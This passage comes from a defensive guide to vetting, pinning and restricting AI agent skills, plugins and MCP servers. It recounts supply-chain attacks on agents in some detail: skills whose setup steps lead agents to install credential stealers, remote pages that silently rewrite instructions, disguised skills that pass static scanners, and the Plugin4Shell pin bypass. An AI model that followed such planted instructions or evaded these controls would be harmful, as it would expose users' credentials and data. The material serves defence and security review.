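A reviewer has to read SKILL.md, including its header, and any reference documents. For a plugin, the reviewer also has to read the manifest, hook settings, server definitions and the marketplace's catalogue entry. The reviewer should read the raw text, because a formatted page hides comments that the model still receives. Liu, Wang and colleagues found instructions in comments and in invisible characters, which some editors can display.

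VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, automatically reviews skills by summarising what each one does, regardless of its description. The review checks whether the skill downloads and runs code, accesses sensitive data, uses the network, or contains instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behaviour. A human reviewer can do the same by writing a few words beside each instruction to record what it does ("reads tickets", "counts complaints by product"), then comparing these notes with the description. Any action the description doesn't cover needs an explanation.

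Vetting a skill takes time. In the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, two security researchers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill they labelled by hand, and longer on skills with scripts.

### Scripts and remote addresses

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, rates scripts in a skill's folder as a high concern. Someone who can read code should check which files each script opens, which programs it starts and what it sends over the network. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a calculator skill whose script gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. Arithmetic needs no network connection, so a reviewer who searched the script for one would have found the problem.

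Next, the reviewer should list every web address in the instructions, scripts and settings, and note what the skill sends there and what it gets back. Addresses that supply code or instructions are the most serious, because they mean the reviewer hasn't seen the whole skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of the skills listed on ClawHub, and 21% of the skills they confirmed as malicious, depend on such addresses. One of their examples, a skill for the site Moltbook, regularly checks the site for new versions of its own instructions. The site's operator could gain control over every agent that uses the skill, even if nothing in the skill itself is malicious. The shop could ask the author for a self-contained version, or save the reviewed text in the skill's folder and delete the line that fetches it.

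Setup steps deserve particular suspicion. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed more than 300 malicious skills on one marketplace. Their setup instructions led the agent to install a program that stole browser credentials, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. A rule against installing programs from unverified sources would have stopped the attack, even if the reviewer had missed every other warning sign.

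### A trial run in isolation

A trial run shows what a skill does when an agent uses it. Liu, Chen and colleagues' setup is a good model. They ran each suspicious skill in a separate container (a closed-off environment on a computer), planted fake passwords and keys, and recorded the skill's network traffic, file access and system calls. They started skills in several ways, with three to five runs each and different inputs, because a skill may misbehave only on certain requests.

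The shop could do this on a small scale with a spare virtual machine and twenty invented tickets. The machine should hold no real customer data or working credentials and have no connection to the company's network. It may need limited internet access, though, because a skill that can't reach its server may do nothing. Afterwards, the reviewer checks which files the skill opened, what it left outside its own folder and which addresses it contacted. If one of the fake keys appears in the outgoing traffic, the skill is stealing credentials.

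For a plugin, the reviewer should record the session from startup to exit, because the conversation won't show everything that hooks and monitors do.

### What should stop an installation

Any one of these findings should be enough to refuse an extension, however well it does on the rest of the review:

- The publisher isn't who the listing claims, or nobody can establish who it is.
- The instructions tell the agent to hide an action from the user, ignore other instructions or turn off a security measure.
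- The extension contains code or text that the reviewer can't read and the author won't explain.
- It downloads a program or instructions from a source that the organisation can't check, and the author won't remove the download.
- It sends data somewhere that its job doesn't require.
- It opens credentials unrelated to its job, or a planted credential leaves the test machine.
- It can't work without access far beyond its job.

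For other problems, the shop can ask the author for a fix and review the new version instead of refusing the skill or plugin. For example, the author may have accidentally left an API key in a file or failed to specify which version of a package to install.

Security-testing skills are hard to vet because their work involves reading credentials and searching for weaknesses. Liu, Wang and colleagues' scanner flagged 67.4% of the security skills in their categorised sample, but they estimated a true rate of about 21.4% after allowing for legitimate tools. The shop's support agent doesn't need these skills, but an organisation with its own security testers could permit some of them for named people in a separate environment.

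Whatever the decision, it applies only to the files that the reviewer saw, because an extension can change after approval.

### How many skills are vulnerable, suspicious or malicious

Published estimates range from more than a third of skills to fewer than one in 600. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the studies counted, though they also drew on different marketplaces.

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and published their analysis in January 2026. Of the 31,132 skills they analysed, 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, a term they use for deliberate malice, careless programming and any pattern that could enable harm. About half of the flagged skills, or 12.8% of the total, had only low-severity problems, such as a package not pinned to a specific version. Another 5.2% of the total had high-severity patterns, which the researchers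 describe as strongly suggesting malicious intent. That figure seems to overstate malice, because when they manually reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills, they found clear signs of malicious intent in only 23.

The companion study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, published in February, covered 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. Of these, 762 did something questionable when the researchers ran them, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. The marketplaces removed all 157. The count of 157 is a minimum, because the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

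According to Snyk's article on its audit, 1,467 of the 3,984 skills scanned (36.82%) had at least one security flaw. The article's headline, "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", is misleading, because the scanners detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills and Snyk's staff confirmed 76 malicious skills. The technical report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues has the same date, sample size and main counts, so the two documents describe one study and can't corroborate each other. They also disagree on how many of ClawHub's skills contained passwords or keys. The article gives 10.9%, but the technical report's table gives 0.7%, which fits much better with the 34 skills mentioned in the report's text.

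ESET (2026), another security vendor, scanned almost 900,000 skills between March and May. It considered more than 25,000 suspicious and blocked more than 3,000, or about 1 in 300, as malicious. ESET defines "malicious" more broadly than Liu, Chen and colleagues do. It includes security-testing tools that attackers could misuse, and a video skill whose author could have changed it to steal the user's API key but apparently hadn't. At the start of the period, ESET had blocked about 600 of 60,000 skills, or 1 in 100, so the number blocked rose fivefold while their share of all scanned skills fell by two-thirds.

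*MalSkills* (2026) ran a detector on about 150,000 skills from seven marketplaces and checked every alarm by hand. The detector flagged 620 skills, and the manual check confirmed 400 as malicious.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, also reported by Snyk | 3,984 | Any security issue | 1,467 | 36.8% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 8,126 | 26.1% |
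| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Suspicious | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | Suspicious | Over 25,000 | About 2.8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | Blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 | About 0.33% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Confirmed malicious | 400 | About 0.27% |
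| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

The complaints skill could be vulnerable, suspicious or malicious. If it installs the newest version of a charting package without checking it, it is vulnerable, though its author means no harm. If it reads a file of passwords, it is suspicious until somebody finds out why. If it sends those passwords to its author, it is malicious. Many skills install packages without checking them, but very few send passwords to their authors.

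Of the skills ESET evaluated more closely, 84% executed commands and 31% downloaded other people's tools. ESET says that many such suspicious behaviours aren't malicious in themselves. It worries more about combinations, such as commands together with credentials and hidden code.

Snyk's 1.9% is still several times higher than the other rates for malicious skills. It covers a single marketplace soon after attackers had targeted it, and it counts copies published under new names separately. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which studied 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, found that most came from a few large campaigns. One busy attacker can therefore change a marketplace's rate within days. None of these studies measures a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, which also depends on which skills people choose.

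### Ox Security's percentages

Ox Security's November 2026 report covers 542,207 components, including Python packages, npm packages, MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 26% of the flagged skills contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (harmful instructions in a tool's description), and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out. None of the flagged skills ran code during installation.

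These are shares of the components that Ox flagged, so they don't measure how common bad skills are, but they can help a reviewer decide what to check. Checking only for code that runs at installation would have found nothing in any of the flagged skills, while reading the instructions would have revealed many problems. Among flagged MCP servers, 22% had prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% had code that runs at installation or when a program loads it.

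Ox also says that 82%, presumably of the flagged components, were malicious in the first version it observed. Comparing new versions of these with older ones would not have helped, because there was no clean version to compare against.

### Are skills with scripts twice as risky?

Liu, Wang and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of skills with only instructions, so skills with scripts were about 1.7 times as likely to have one (40.6 ÷ 24.2). They state that skills with scripts are "2.12× more likely" to contain vulnerabilities, but 2.12 is the odds ratio, not the ratio of the two percentages.

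The odds are the number of skills with a vulnerability divided by the number without one. They are 40.6 ÷ 59.4, or 0.68, for skills with scripts and 24.2 ÷ 75.8, or 0.32, for the others, so the odds ratio is about 2.1. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates when both rates are small, but it makes the difference look larger than it is when the rates are as high as these.

The gap doesn't prove that scripts cause the vulnerabilities either. Skills longer than 500 lines also had more vulnerabilities. Most of the study's 14 patterns describe things that code does, so the scanner has more to match in a skill with scripts.

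Only 11.5% of the skills had scripts, so instruction-only skills made up roughly four-fifths of those with a vulnerability. An organisation that reviewed only skills with scripts would miss most of the problems this study found.

### Scanning the files and watching the skill run

A static scanner checks a skill's files without running them, by matching known patterns, using a language model to assess them, or both. It is quick enough to check a whole marketplace. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes an Enterprise feature that checks third-party skills and plugins when someone uploads or edits them, before they can run in the organisation.

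Marketplaces also scan skills, but some malicious ones get through. *MalSkills* found them on all seven marketplaces it examined, including ClawHub, which has its own moderation and VirusTotal's checks. A skill with a clean scan in its listing still needs the rest of the review.

Scanners also vary widely in accuracy. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, one called Skill Security Scan caught 8.7% of the malicious skills. The similarly named SkillScan-Security caught 84%, but more than four in ten of its alarms were false. A vendor's own figures may overstate how well its product works, even if the vendor is honest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that their critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but they had found those skills by checking what the same scanners flagged, so any malicious skills the scanners missed were left out of the calculation.

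ESET warns about skills advertised as security scanners. Some only look up files and addresses in an online database, and the agent may then confidently declare an untested skill safe.

The main weakness of static scanning is that a skill's author can change how it looks without changing what it does. *Cloak and Detonate*, a 2026 study by Ji, Xu and colleagues from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that disguised malicious skills passed most static scanners.

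The same researchers built a detector that runs a skill with an ordinary agent in a sandbox. When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, the detector supplies a labelled substitute and tracks the label as the data moves through other files, programs and messages. It raises an alarm if the data goes to an unapproved address, or if the agent or a script writes outside permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

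The detector caught 87% of 622 real malicious skills, averaged over their original and disguised forms, and raised false alarms on about 2% of 150 harmless test skills. When it didn't track where data went, false alarms rose to 16%, because a harmless skill that only opened a sensitive file looked like one that stole it. In a manual trial run, the reviewer should also check where data went before concluding that a skill steals it.

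Most misses happened because the agent read a malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to detect. Other missed skills needed a server, key or account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran out of time. A trial run that detects nothing therefore doesn't prove that a skill is harmless, because a different agent, or the same one in another run, might carry out an instruction that was ignored in the trial.

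Running a skill in a sandbox and watching what it did took 153 seconds on average, compared with 21 seconds for a static scanner from Cisco. The scanner caught 98.6% of real, undisguised malicious skills, while the sandbox caught 87.6%. It makes sense to use both, starting with the faster scan. Ji and colleagues regard static scanning as "hygiene" and would not rely on it to decide which skills to trust.

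### What an alarm is worth

A detector that catches 87% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would still raise mostly false alarms at the rates ESET found, because harmless skills are so much more common.

Take 30,000 skills, of which 1 in 300 is malicious:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Harmless | 598 | 29,302 | 29,900 |
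| Total | 685 | 29,315 | 30,000 |

Only 87 of the 685 skills the detector flags are malicious, or about 13%. The detector also misses 13 of the 100 malicious skills. This miss rate is also 13%, but only by coincidence.

The 13% combines figures from different samples and is an illustration, not a forecast for any company. The 1 in 300 comes from ESET's count of published skills, which defines "malicious" broadly. The 87% comes from the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*'s collection that the researchers could run in a Linux sandbox, and that collection includes a few large campaigns. The 2% represents only three false alarms in a benchmark of 150 harmless skills. With six false alarms, the share of true alarms would be about 7%. With three false alarms but Snyk's malicious rate of 1.9%, it would be about 46%.

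Still, the detector would save a great deal of work. If a manual review takes 15 to 30 minutes, checking 685 alarms would take about 170 to 340 hours, while checking all 30,000 skills would take at least 7,500. A skill that passes the test also has only about a 1 in 2,250 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 300 before testing.

At these rates, a company that vets 50 skills a year would see about one false alarm a year and encounter a malicious skill about once every six years. After several false alarms, reviewers may start approving flagged skills without looking closely. A person should therefore investigate each alarm and record its cause before anyone overrides it.

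## Controlling updates and removing compromised extensions

Even if the online shop reviews the complaints skill carefully in October, the skill could change, and by November the shop could be running instructions that nobody there has seen. Pinning prevents some of these changes. The shop also needs a way to detect the others and a procedure for removing an extension that has become harmful.

### How an extension changes after approval

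Plugins most commonly change after review through automatic updates. When the author releases version 1.5, the agent's software downloads it in the background. Most updates are harmless and some fix security bugs, but any update can add code that the reviewer hasn't read.

If an extension always runs the latest version of a package, whoever publishes the package decides what runs. Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Supply Chain Collapse* (2026) describes how attackers stole the credentials for publishing Cline CLI, a coding agent, on npm. They released version 2.3.0, which also installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours. Anyone whose settings specified an earlier version would have avoided it.

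If a skill fetches instructions from a web page, as the Moltbook skill does, the page's owner can rewrite them at any time. The publisher of a remote MCP server can also replace its code or tool descriptions without changing the address in the user's settings.

A repository can also pass to someone else when its author sells it or an attacker steals the author's account. CraftedSignal (2026) explains that when GitHub users rename their accounts, other people can claim the old names. A marketplace that still links to an old address will then send users to the new holder's files. CraftedSignal cites a study that found 121 skills depending on seven repositories that could be taken over this way. The most popular skill had over 2,000 downloads.

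### What pinning stops

Pinning fixes an extension to one reviewed version, but some pins are more reliable than others. Authors often mark a release with a tag such as `v3`, which they can later move to different code. Stephane Robert's blog describes an attack on two components for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, which exposed any project that referred to them by tag. Pinning to a commit hash is safer. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, calculates this 40-character code from the files and their history, so any change to these produces a different hash, as the blog pipebreach points out.

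The table assumes that the organisation pins to a full hash, or to an exact version number for a package.

| Route of change | Does pinning stop it? | What else helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic update | Yes, if the agent checks that it received the pinned version | Turning off automatic updates |
| Package set to "latest" | Only if the pin covers the package as well as the extension | Exact versions for the packages it depends on too |
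| Instructions on a remote page | No | A saved copy of the reviewed text, with the link removed |
| Remote server altered by its publisher | No | Regular comparison of its tool definitions with a saved copy; narrow credentials |
| Repository taken over | Yes, until the organisation moves the pin | Installing from the organisation's own copy; checking the owner before each update |

Straiker, a security vendor, recommends pinning the programs behind local MCP servers and turning off their automatic updates in production. Customers can't do either with a remote server. Comparing tool definitions will reveal a rewritten description, but the publisher could start copying customers' data without changing the description. Narrow credentials limit what the publisher could copy.

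### AIR's test skill

The security company AIR built a skill to demonstrate an attack through a remote page, and published the results in June 2026. The skill, `brand-landingpage`, helped people make a web page with Google's design tool, Stitch. Its setup steps sent the agent to a documentation site that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examined the skill's public files and found no malicious lines. Hoppe thinks that, apart from the address, the instructions are what a competent author would write for a new tool.

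According to Blogspan's *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, the skill's link first led to the real Stitch documentation, and AIR changed the page behind it once many people had installed the skill. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into the marketplace skills.sh had passed the skill because they checked the package and not the page it linked to. AIR also got the skill accepted into a repository with about 36,000 stars, so it benefited from that project's reputation.

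AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but Blogspan notes that nobody has independently confirmed this figure. AIR's later report, *Plugin4Shell*, claims that AIR "seized control" of these agents. AIR could have done so, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill only collected the user's email address in the test.

Pinning the skill's version would not have helped, because the attack did not require any change to the skill's files. A reviewer could have stopped the attack by checking whether the documentation address belonged to Google. After installation, a rule that let the agent download only from approved sites would have blocked the altered page.

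### AIR's count of hijacked skills

In separate research that it calls SkillJacking, AIR counted 925 skills that "were hijacked" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Both numbers are self-reported. It's unclear who did the hijacking, because Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* describes the research both as AIR's demonstration of a takeover and as a discovery that skills had already changed hands. The 925 hijackings may therefore not all have been criminal attacks.

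The count is more than seven times the 121 skills in the study that CraftedSignal cites. The two counts may cover different marketplaces or use different tests for a takeover, so neither confirms the other. Both show that one repository can supply many skills, and that its new owner would get all of them at once.

### The credential thieves on skills.sh

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an actual attack in July. Someone copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a very similar name. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the originals, were collecting installs on skills.sh. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document that led agents to download and run a program for stealing credentials. The program searched for server keys, cloud and database passwords, tokens for publishing software, and the settings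 of AI tools.

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. Zenity reached this total by adding up the installs for every skill in the family. Many of the skills referred to one another, so one person could be counted several times. The total also includes people who installed a clean copy before 11 July, and Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were. The install counts come from the marketplace's public counters, unlike AIR's 26,000, which comes from the vendor's own records.

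The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Other people spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed up for 22 days after they became malicious. A company that waited a week before installing anything new would have avoided both packages but could still have installed the skills. Skill marketplaces seem to get much less scrutiny than older software registries, so waiting for others to find problems is a poor defence for now.

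Pinning the 5 July version would have kept out the harmful setup document. Checking the publisher would have worked even earlier, because the organisation behind the skills wasn't Paperclip's. A reviewer who read only the main SKILL.md files would have missed the harmful command, because it was in the separate setup document, which the agent opened only when Paperclip needed installing.

### Plugin4Shell

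Pinning only works if the agent loads the version named in the pin. On 17 September 2026, AIR reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin from Git but didn't confirm that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the agent would still report the pinned version as installed. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing check as one line that compares the code received with the pin and stops if they differ.

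AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because plugins can update in the background, which AIR says happens by default in Claude Code and Codex. When a marketplace approves a new version and moves its pin, the agent repeats the faulty step, so the substituted code can reach people who installed the plugin long before. AIR built working demonstrations against all four agents. The "millions of agents affected" in its headline are agents exposed to the flaw, not agents known to have been attacked. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers using them were safe.

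Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Product | Fixed version | Status on 27 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic had confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
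| GitHub Copilot | None reported | The changelog had no entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google had told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product and wouldn't patch it |

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity doesn't have the plugin pinning system that the attack relies on. The flaw therefore doesn't apply there, but an organisation that switches will need another way to keep its plugins at a reviewed version.

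According to GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, later changes to a repository's branches don't affect a pinned plugin. AIR says it broke that guarantee. As a code host, GitHub rejects the misleading branch names that the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot depends on. AIR replies that this isn't enough, because the agents also support hosts that allow such names, including Bitbucket and companies' own Git servers. The attack on Gemini CLI doesn't need those names.

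AIR is right that only a check inside the agent fixes the flaw for every host. Still, a company that uses Copilot and installs plugins only from GitHub is at much less risk than the word "unpatched" suggests. A company can also keep its own copy of each approved plugin in a repository that only its staff control. An attacker then can't tamper with the repository, whichever of the four agents the company uses.

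Organisations should let the agent software update promptly, even while they hold back updates to its extensions. They can't rely on release notes to know when an update is needed, as the Claude Code fix shows. Plugin4Shell also had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw, as of 18 September. Tools that look for CVE numbers could miss it, so administrators have to compare version numbers instead.

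### Dividing effort between first review and updates

AIR's test skill and the Paperclip copies both started clean. Ox Security found that 82%, most likely of the MCP servers it identified as malicious, were already malicious in the first version it observed, which suggests that starting clean is less common. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say what the figure covers, but reports it directly after two statistics about MCP servers. The figure could also include the malicious packages and skills in the study, but it doesn't describe skills alone.

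If roughly the same proportion holds for extensions in general, 82 of every 100 malicious ones would be harmful from the start. Pinning would only preserve the harmful version, so the first review has to catch these. The other 18 would turn harmful later, when only update control could help. Eighteen is probably too low, because Ox's data began only in July, and a component that turned malicious in May would appear to have been malicious from the start.

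The percentage also gives an extension with ten users the same weight as one with a hundred thousand. An attacker who waits for people to install a clean version may reach far more users, so 18% of the malicious extensions could cause more than 18% of the harm.

Most of the careful reading should still go into the first review. Updates need a quicker routine because there are so many. Suppose a company has 50 skills that each change once a month. At the 15 to 30 minutes per skill that Liu, Wang and colleagues' reviewers needed, the first reviews would take 12.5 to 25 hours in total. Reviewing all 600 updates in a year as carefully would take 150 to 300 hours. If the company pins every skill to its approved version and moves the pins once a quarter, it has 200 updates to review, which would take 50 to 100 hours, or less if reviewers read only what has changed since the approved version. They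 should look for new web addresses, hooks, packages and permissions, and check that the repository still has the same owner. Urgent security fixes can't wait for the end of the quarter, so they need a quick review of their own.

### Why delisting doesn't clean machines

Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the malicious Paperclip skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. That stopped new downloads from those pages, but installed copies stay on users' disks, and agents will keep loading them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who installed the skills have to remove them by hand.

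Zenity also warns that copies may survive in other people's repositories and on sites that collect skills, where somebody could install them again. For example, Hoppe found AIR's test skill still in a public repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. The skill's links lead to a domain that AIR owns. If AIR lets the registration lapse, the next owner could write new instructions for every remaining copy.

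### Removing a compromised extension

The clean-up needed depends on whether the malicious program ran. If it did, Zenity advises treating the agent and its computer as compromised. If someone only installed or used the skill, the organisation should investigate and, unless it can rule out that the program ran, replace any credentials the program could have reached.

Suppose the online shop learns that its reviews plugin turned malicious in an update three weeks ago. It could work in this order:

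1. Disable the plugin for every user and end all open sessions, because a plugin's background monitors can keep running after someone disables it. Take affected computers off the network. Keep a copy of the plugin's files and the logs for investigators, somewhere no agent can load them.
2. Delete the local copies. The shop's inventory shows who has the plugin, but staff may also have copied its reporting skill into a personal folder, a project or a shared drive. Searching for a distinctive sentence from the skill will find copies with a different name. Anything the plugin installed has to go too. Uninstalling the bad Cline release, for example, wouldn't necessarily have removed OpenClaw. If the malicious program ran, it's safer to wipe the computer and reinstall its software than to hunt for every trace.
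3. Revoke and replace credentials, working from a clean computer so that the malware can't collect the new ones. This covers every password, key and token that the plugin or the agent could reach, not only the plugin's own API key. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can act through sessions in which the agent is already logged in. The shop should therefore sign the agent out of its services as well as change the passwords. Credentials for publishing software are urgent, because an attacker can use them to infect other people, as happened with Cline.
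4. Check what the plugin may have left elsewhere. Someone should read the agent's stored memory and the instruction files it loads at the start of a session, then go through the hook settings and the scheduled tasks, both in the agent's software and in the operating system. A single leftover line could direct the agent to install the plugin again.
5. Review the logs from the date the harmful version became available, not the date the shop heard about it. For the Paperclip skills, that means starting from 11 July instead of 2 August. The agent's usage logs can show emails or file searches that nobody requested, while network logs can show a program contacting the attacker's addresses, which Zenity has published for its case. Finding no malicious file on a computer proves little, since the attacker's instructions in that case deleted the program after it ran.

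If the logs don't go back far enough, the shop should assume that the program ran. It should also check its backups before restoring anything, because any made in the past three weeks may contain the plugin. If the marketing manager still wants a reviews plugin, the shop should vet the replacement as a new extension, even if it is a newer version from the same author.

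## Restricting which extensions can be installed

Vetting protects the online shop only if staff don't install unvetted extensions. Administrators can enforce this through managed settings, which users can't override. The options range from no restriction to a complete ban, and the stricter ones take up more of users' time.

### From no restriction to a complete ban

| Policy | What users can add | What it costs | When it fits |
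| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | Anything | The organisation learns about harmful extensions after people have installed them | A few experienced developers, on machines without customer data |
| Denylist | Anything that isn't on the list | Someone has to identify each harmful extension first | Blocking a known threat quickly |
| Soft allowlist | Listed extensions, and any that users add to the list themselves | Little protection against a careless user | Trying out a list before enforcing it |
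| Approved catalogue | Only listed extensions | Users wait for reviews, and reviewers have to keep up with requests | Staff who need different tools |
| Fixed set | Nothing beyond the set that everyone gets | Some people lack a tool they need | Many people doing the same job |
| Complete ban | Nothing | Users copy data between programs by hand | Very sensitive systems, or the first hours of an incident |

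A denylist could have quickly blocked the Paperclip copies once Zenity reported them, but it would not have stopped them in the three weeks before. The author of a blocked extension can also republish it at a new address.

Cline advises most organisations to use an allowlist for its coding agent rather than block all local MCP servers, so that developers keep useful tools and someone still reviews each server. This is good advice for an organisation that can keep up with requests to add servers. At 15 to 30 minutes a review, 100 requests a year would take 25 to 50 hours. If nobody has that time, a fixed set of a few useful servers may be better than an allowlist that is meant to grow but never does.

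Claude Code has no built-in catalogue of MCP servers for users to browse. Anthropic suggests publishing the list of approved servers and the commands for adding them on an internal wiki, or packaging the servers as plugins in a company marketplace.

To allow only a fixed set of MCP servers, an administrator puts a `managed-mcp.json` file on each machine. Claude Code then loads the servers in the file and ignores those that users or plugins add. Anyone who uses the machine can read the file, so it shouldn't contain passwords or keys. An empty server list blocks all MCP servers except those that an app registers for its own use and those that the administrator provides through a separate setting, `managedMcpServers`. The agent can still use its shell and skills, because the file restricts only MCP servers.

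The shop could combine two of these policies. Its support staff all do the same job, so they could have a fixed set of extensions, and its developers could choose from a catalogue. The administrator would deploy different files to the two groups' computers.

### How Claude Code decides whether a server loads

Claude Code runs three checks before it loads an MCP server, and repeats them when a user reconnects one:

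1. **Merge the lists.** Claude Code combines the entries from the administrator's, user's and project's settings into one denylist and one allowlist. If the administrator has set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, only the administrator's allowlist counts, but the denylists still merge.
2. **Check the denylist.** If the server matches any entry, Claude Code blocks it, and nothing can override this.
3. **Check the allowlist.** If there is no allowlist, the server loads. Otherwise it has to match an entry.

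Users can therefore always block more servers for themselves, but they can't unblock one that the administrator has denied.

Anthropic exempts some servers from the allowlist: most of those that the organisation itself provides, built-in ones such as Claude in Chrome, and the Slack tools that Claude Tag uses to read and answer a thread. An administrator can block these only with a denylist entry. None of the three checks applies to servers that an app registers inside its own process.

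### Matching by address, command or name

An entry on either list identifies servers by address, by command or by name.

An address entry (`serverUrl`) covers remote servers and can contain `*` as a wildcard. A port is a number that distinguishes the services running at one address, and secure web traffic normally uses 443. An entry that gives the full hostname and no port covers only the standard port, while an entry with a wildcard in the hostname covers every port.

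A command entry (`serverCommand`) covers local servers and must match the whole command that starts the server, including every argument in the same order. Claude Code compares the text of the command, so a match doesn't guarantee that the same program runs. For example, unless the command pins a package's version, the entry allows every future version. Claude Code also doesn't compare the environment variables in the server's configuration, some of which can change what code a program loads when it starts. An administrator who needs to control these variables can define the server in `managed-mcp.json`.

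A name entry (`serverName`) matches the label the user gave the server. Because users choose these labels, Anthropic warns that a name entry "is not a security control" on either list. A user can get around a denylist name entry by renaming the server.

Claude Code reduces this risk by ignoring names on the allowlist where a stricter kind of entry exists. If the list contains any addresses, every remote server must match one of them, and if it contains any commands, every local server must match one of those. But a list that contains a command and the name `github` but no address still admits a remote server at any address if the user names it `github`.

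### Four servers against a short allowlist

Suppose the shop's helpdesk company runs several MCP servers, including a beta version that the shop doesn't want. The shop's IT team also has its own customer server, which runs locally. The administrator could write:

```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://*.helpdesk.example/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["node", "/opt/shop/customer-server.js"] }
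  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "*://beta.helpdesk.example:*/*" }
  ]
}
```

A developer then tries to add four servers:

| Server | Denylist | Allowlist | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote, at `https://mcp.helpdesk.example/v1` | No match | Matches the address | Loads |
| Remote, at `https://beta.helpdesk.example/v1` | Match | Claude Code doesn't get this far | Blocked |
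| Remote, at `https://tools.example.net/mcp`, with the name `helpdesk` | No match | No address matches, and the name doesn't count | Blocked |
| Local, started with `node /opt/shop/customer-server.js --debug` | No match | The extra argument breaks the match | Blocked |

The local server would load without `--debug`. Exact matching is inconvenient when the extra argument is harmless, but it also blocks added arguments that can change which files or accounts a program uses.

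The denylist entry uses a wildcard port because `https://beta.helpdesk.example/*` would block the beta server only on port 443. On port 8443, the server would pass the denylist and match the allowlist, whose wildcard hostname covers every port.

### Marketplace restrictions for plugins

An MCP allowlist applies to the servers inside a plugin but not to its skills, hooks or monitors. To control where whole plugins come from, an administrator can set `strictKnownMarketplaces`. If the setting is absent, users can add any marketplace. If it is an empty list, they can't add any, including Anthropic's official one. Otherwise they can add only the marketplaces on the list.

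According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the list before it downloads anything, both when a user adds a marketplace and when it installs or updates a plugin. So a marketplace that a user has already added can't supply new plugins or updates if it isn't on the list. These checks don't remove plugins that are already installed, but an administrator can block a particular plugin by setting it to `false` under `enabledPlugins` in managed settings.

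The list controls which marketplaces staff can use, but not which plugins they can install from them. If the shop approves a public marketplace with 300 plugins, staff can install all 300 and any that the marketplace's owner adds later. To allow only vetted plugins, the shop can instead list its own marketplace containing copies of them.

Two kinds of installation need separate settings. A marketplace entry can have Claude Code run a command on the user's machine to produce the plugin, which `disableCommandPluginSources` blocks. Users can also load plugins for a single run with a startup option, unless the administrator sets `disableSideloadFlags`. If the organisation accepts other people's plugins but not their hooks, `allowManagedHooksOnly` blocks the hooks and, since version 2.1.310, the plugins' monitors as well.

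A mistake in the list can block a marketplace the administrator meant to allow. Anthropic explains that Claude Code treats two addresses as different if only one ends in a slash or in `.git`. An entry for a repository also doesn't match the same repository with a branch specified. If people use several forms of address for a company's own Git server, an entry for the whole host avoids this problem.

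### Skills in folders and repositories

A marketplace allowlist doesn't block skills that a user copies into a personal folder or receives inside a project, though it does block whole plugins placed in a skills folder.

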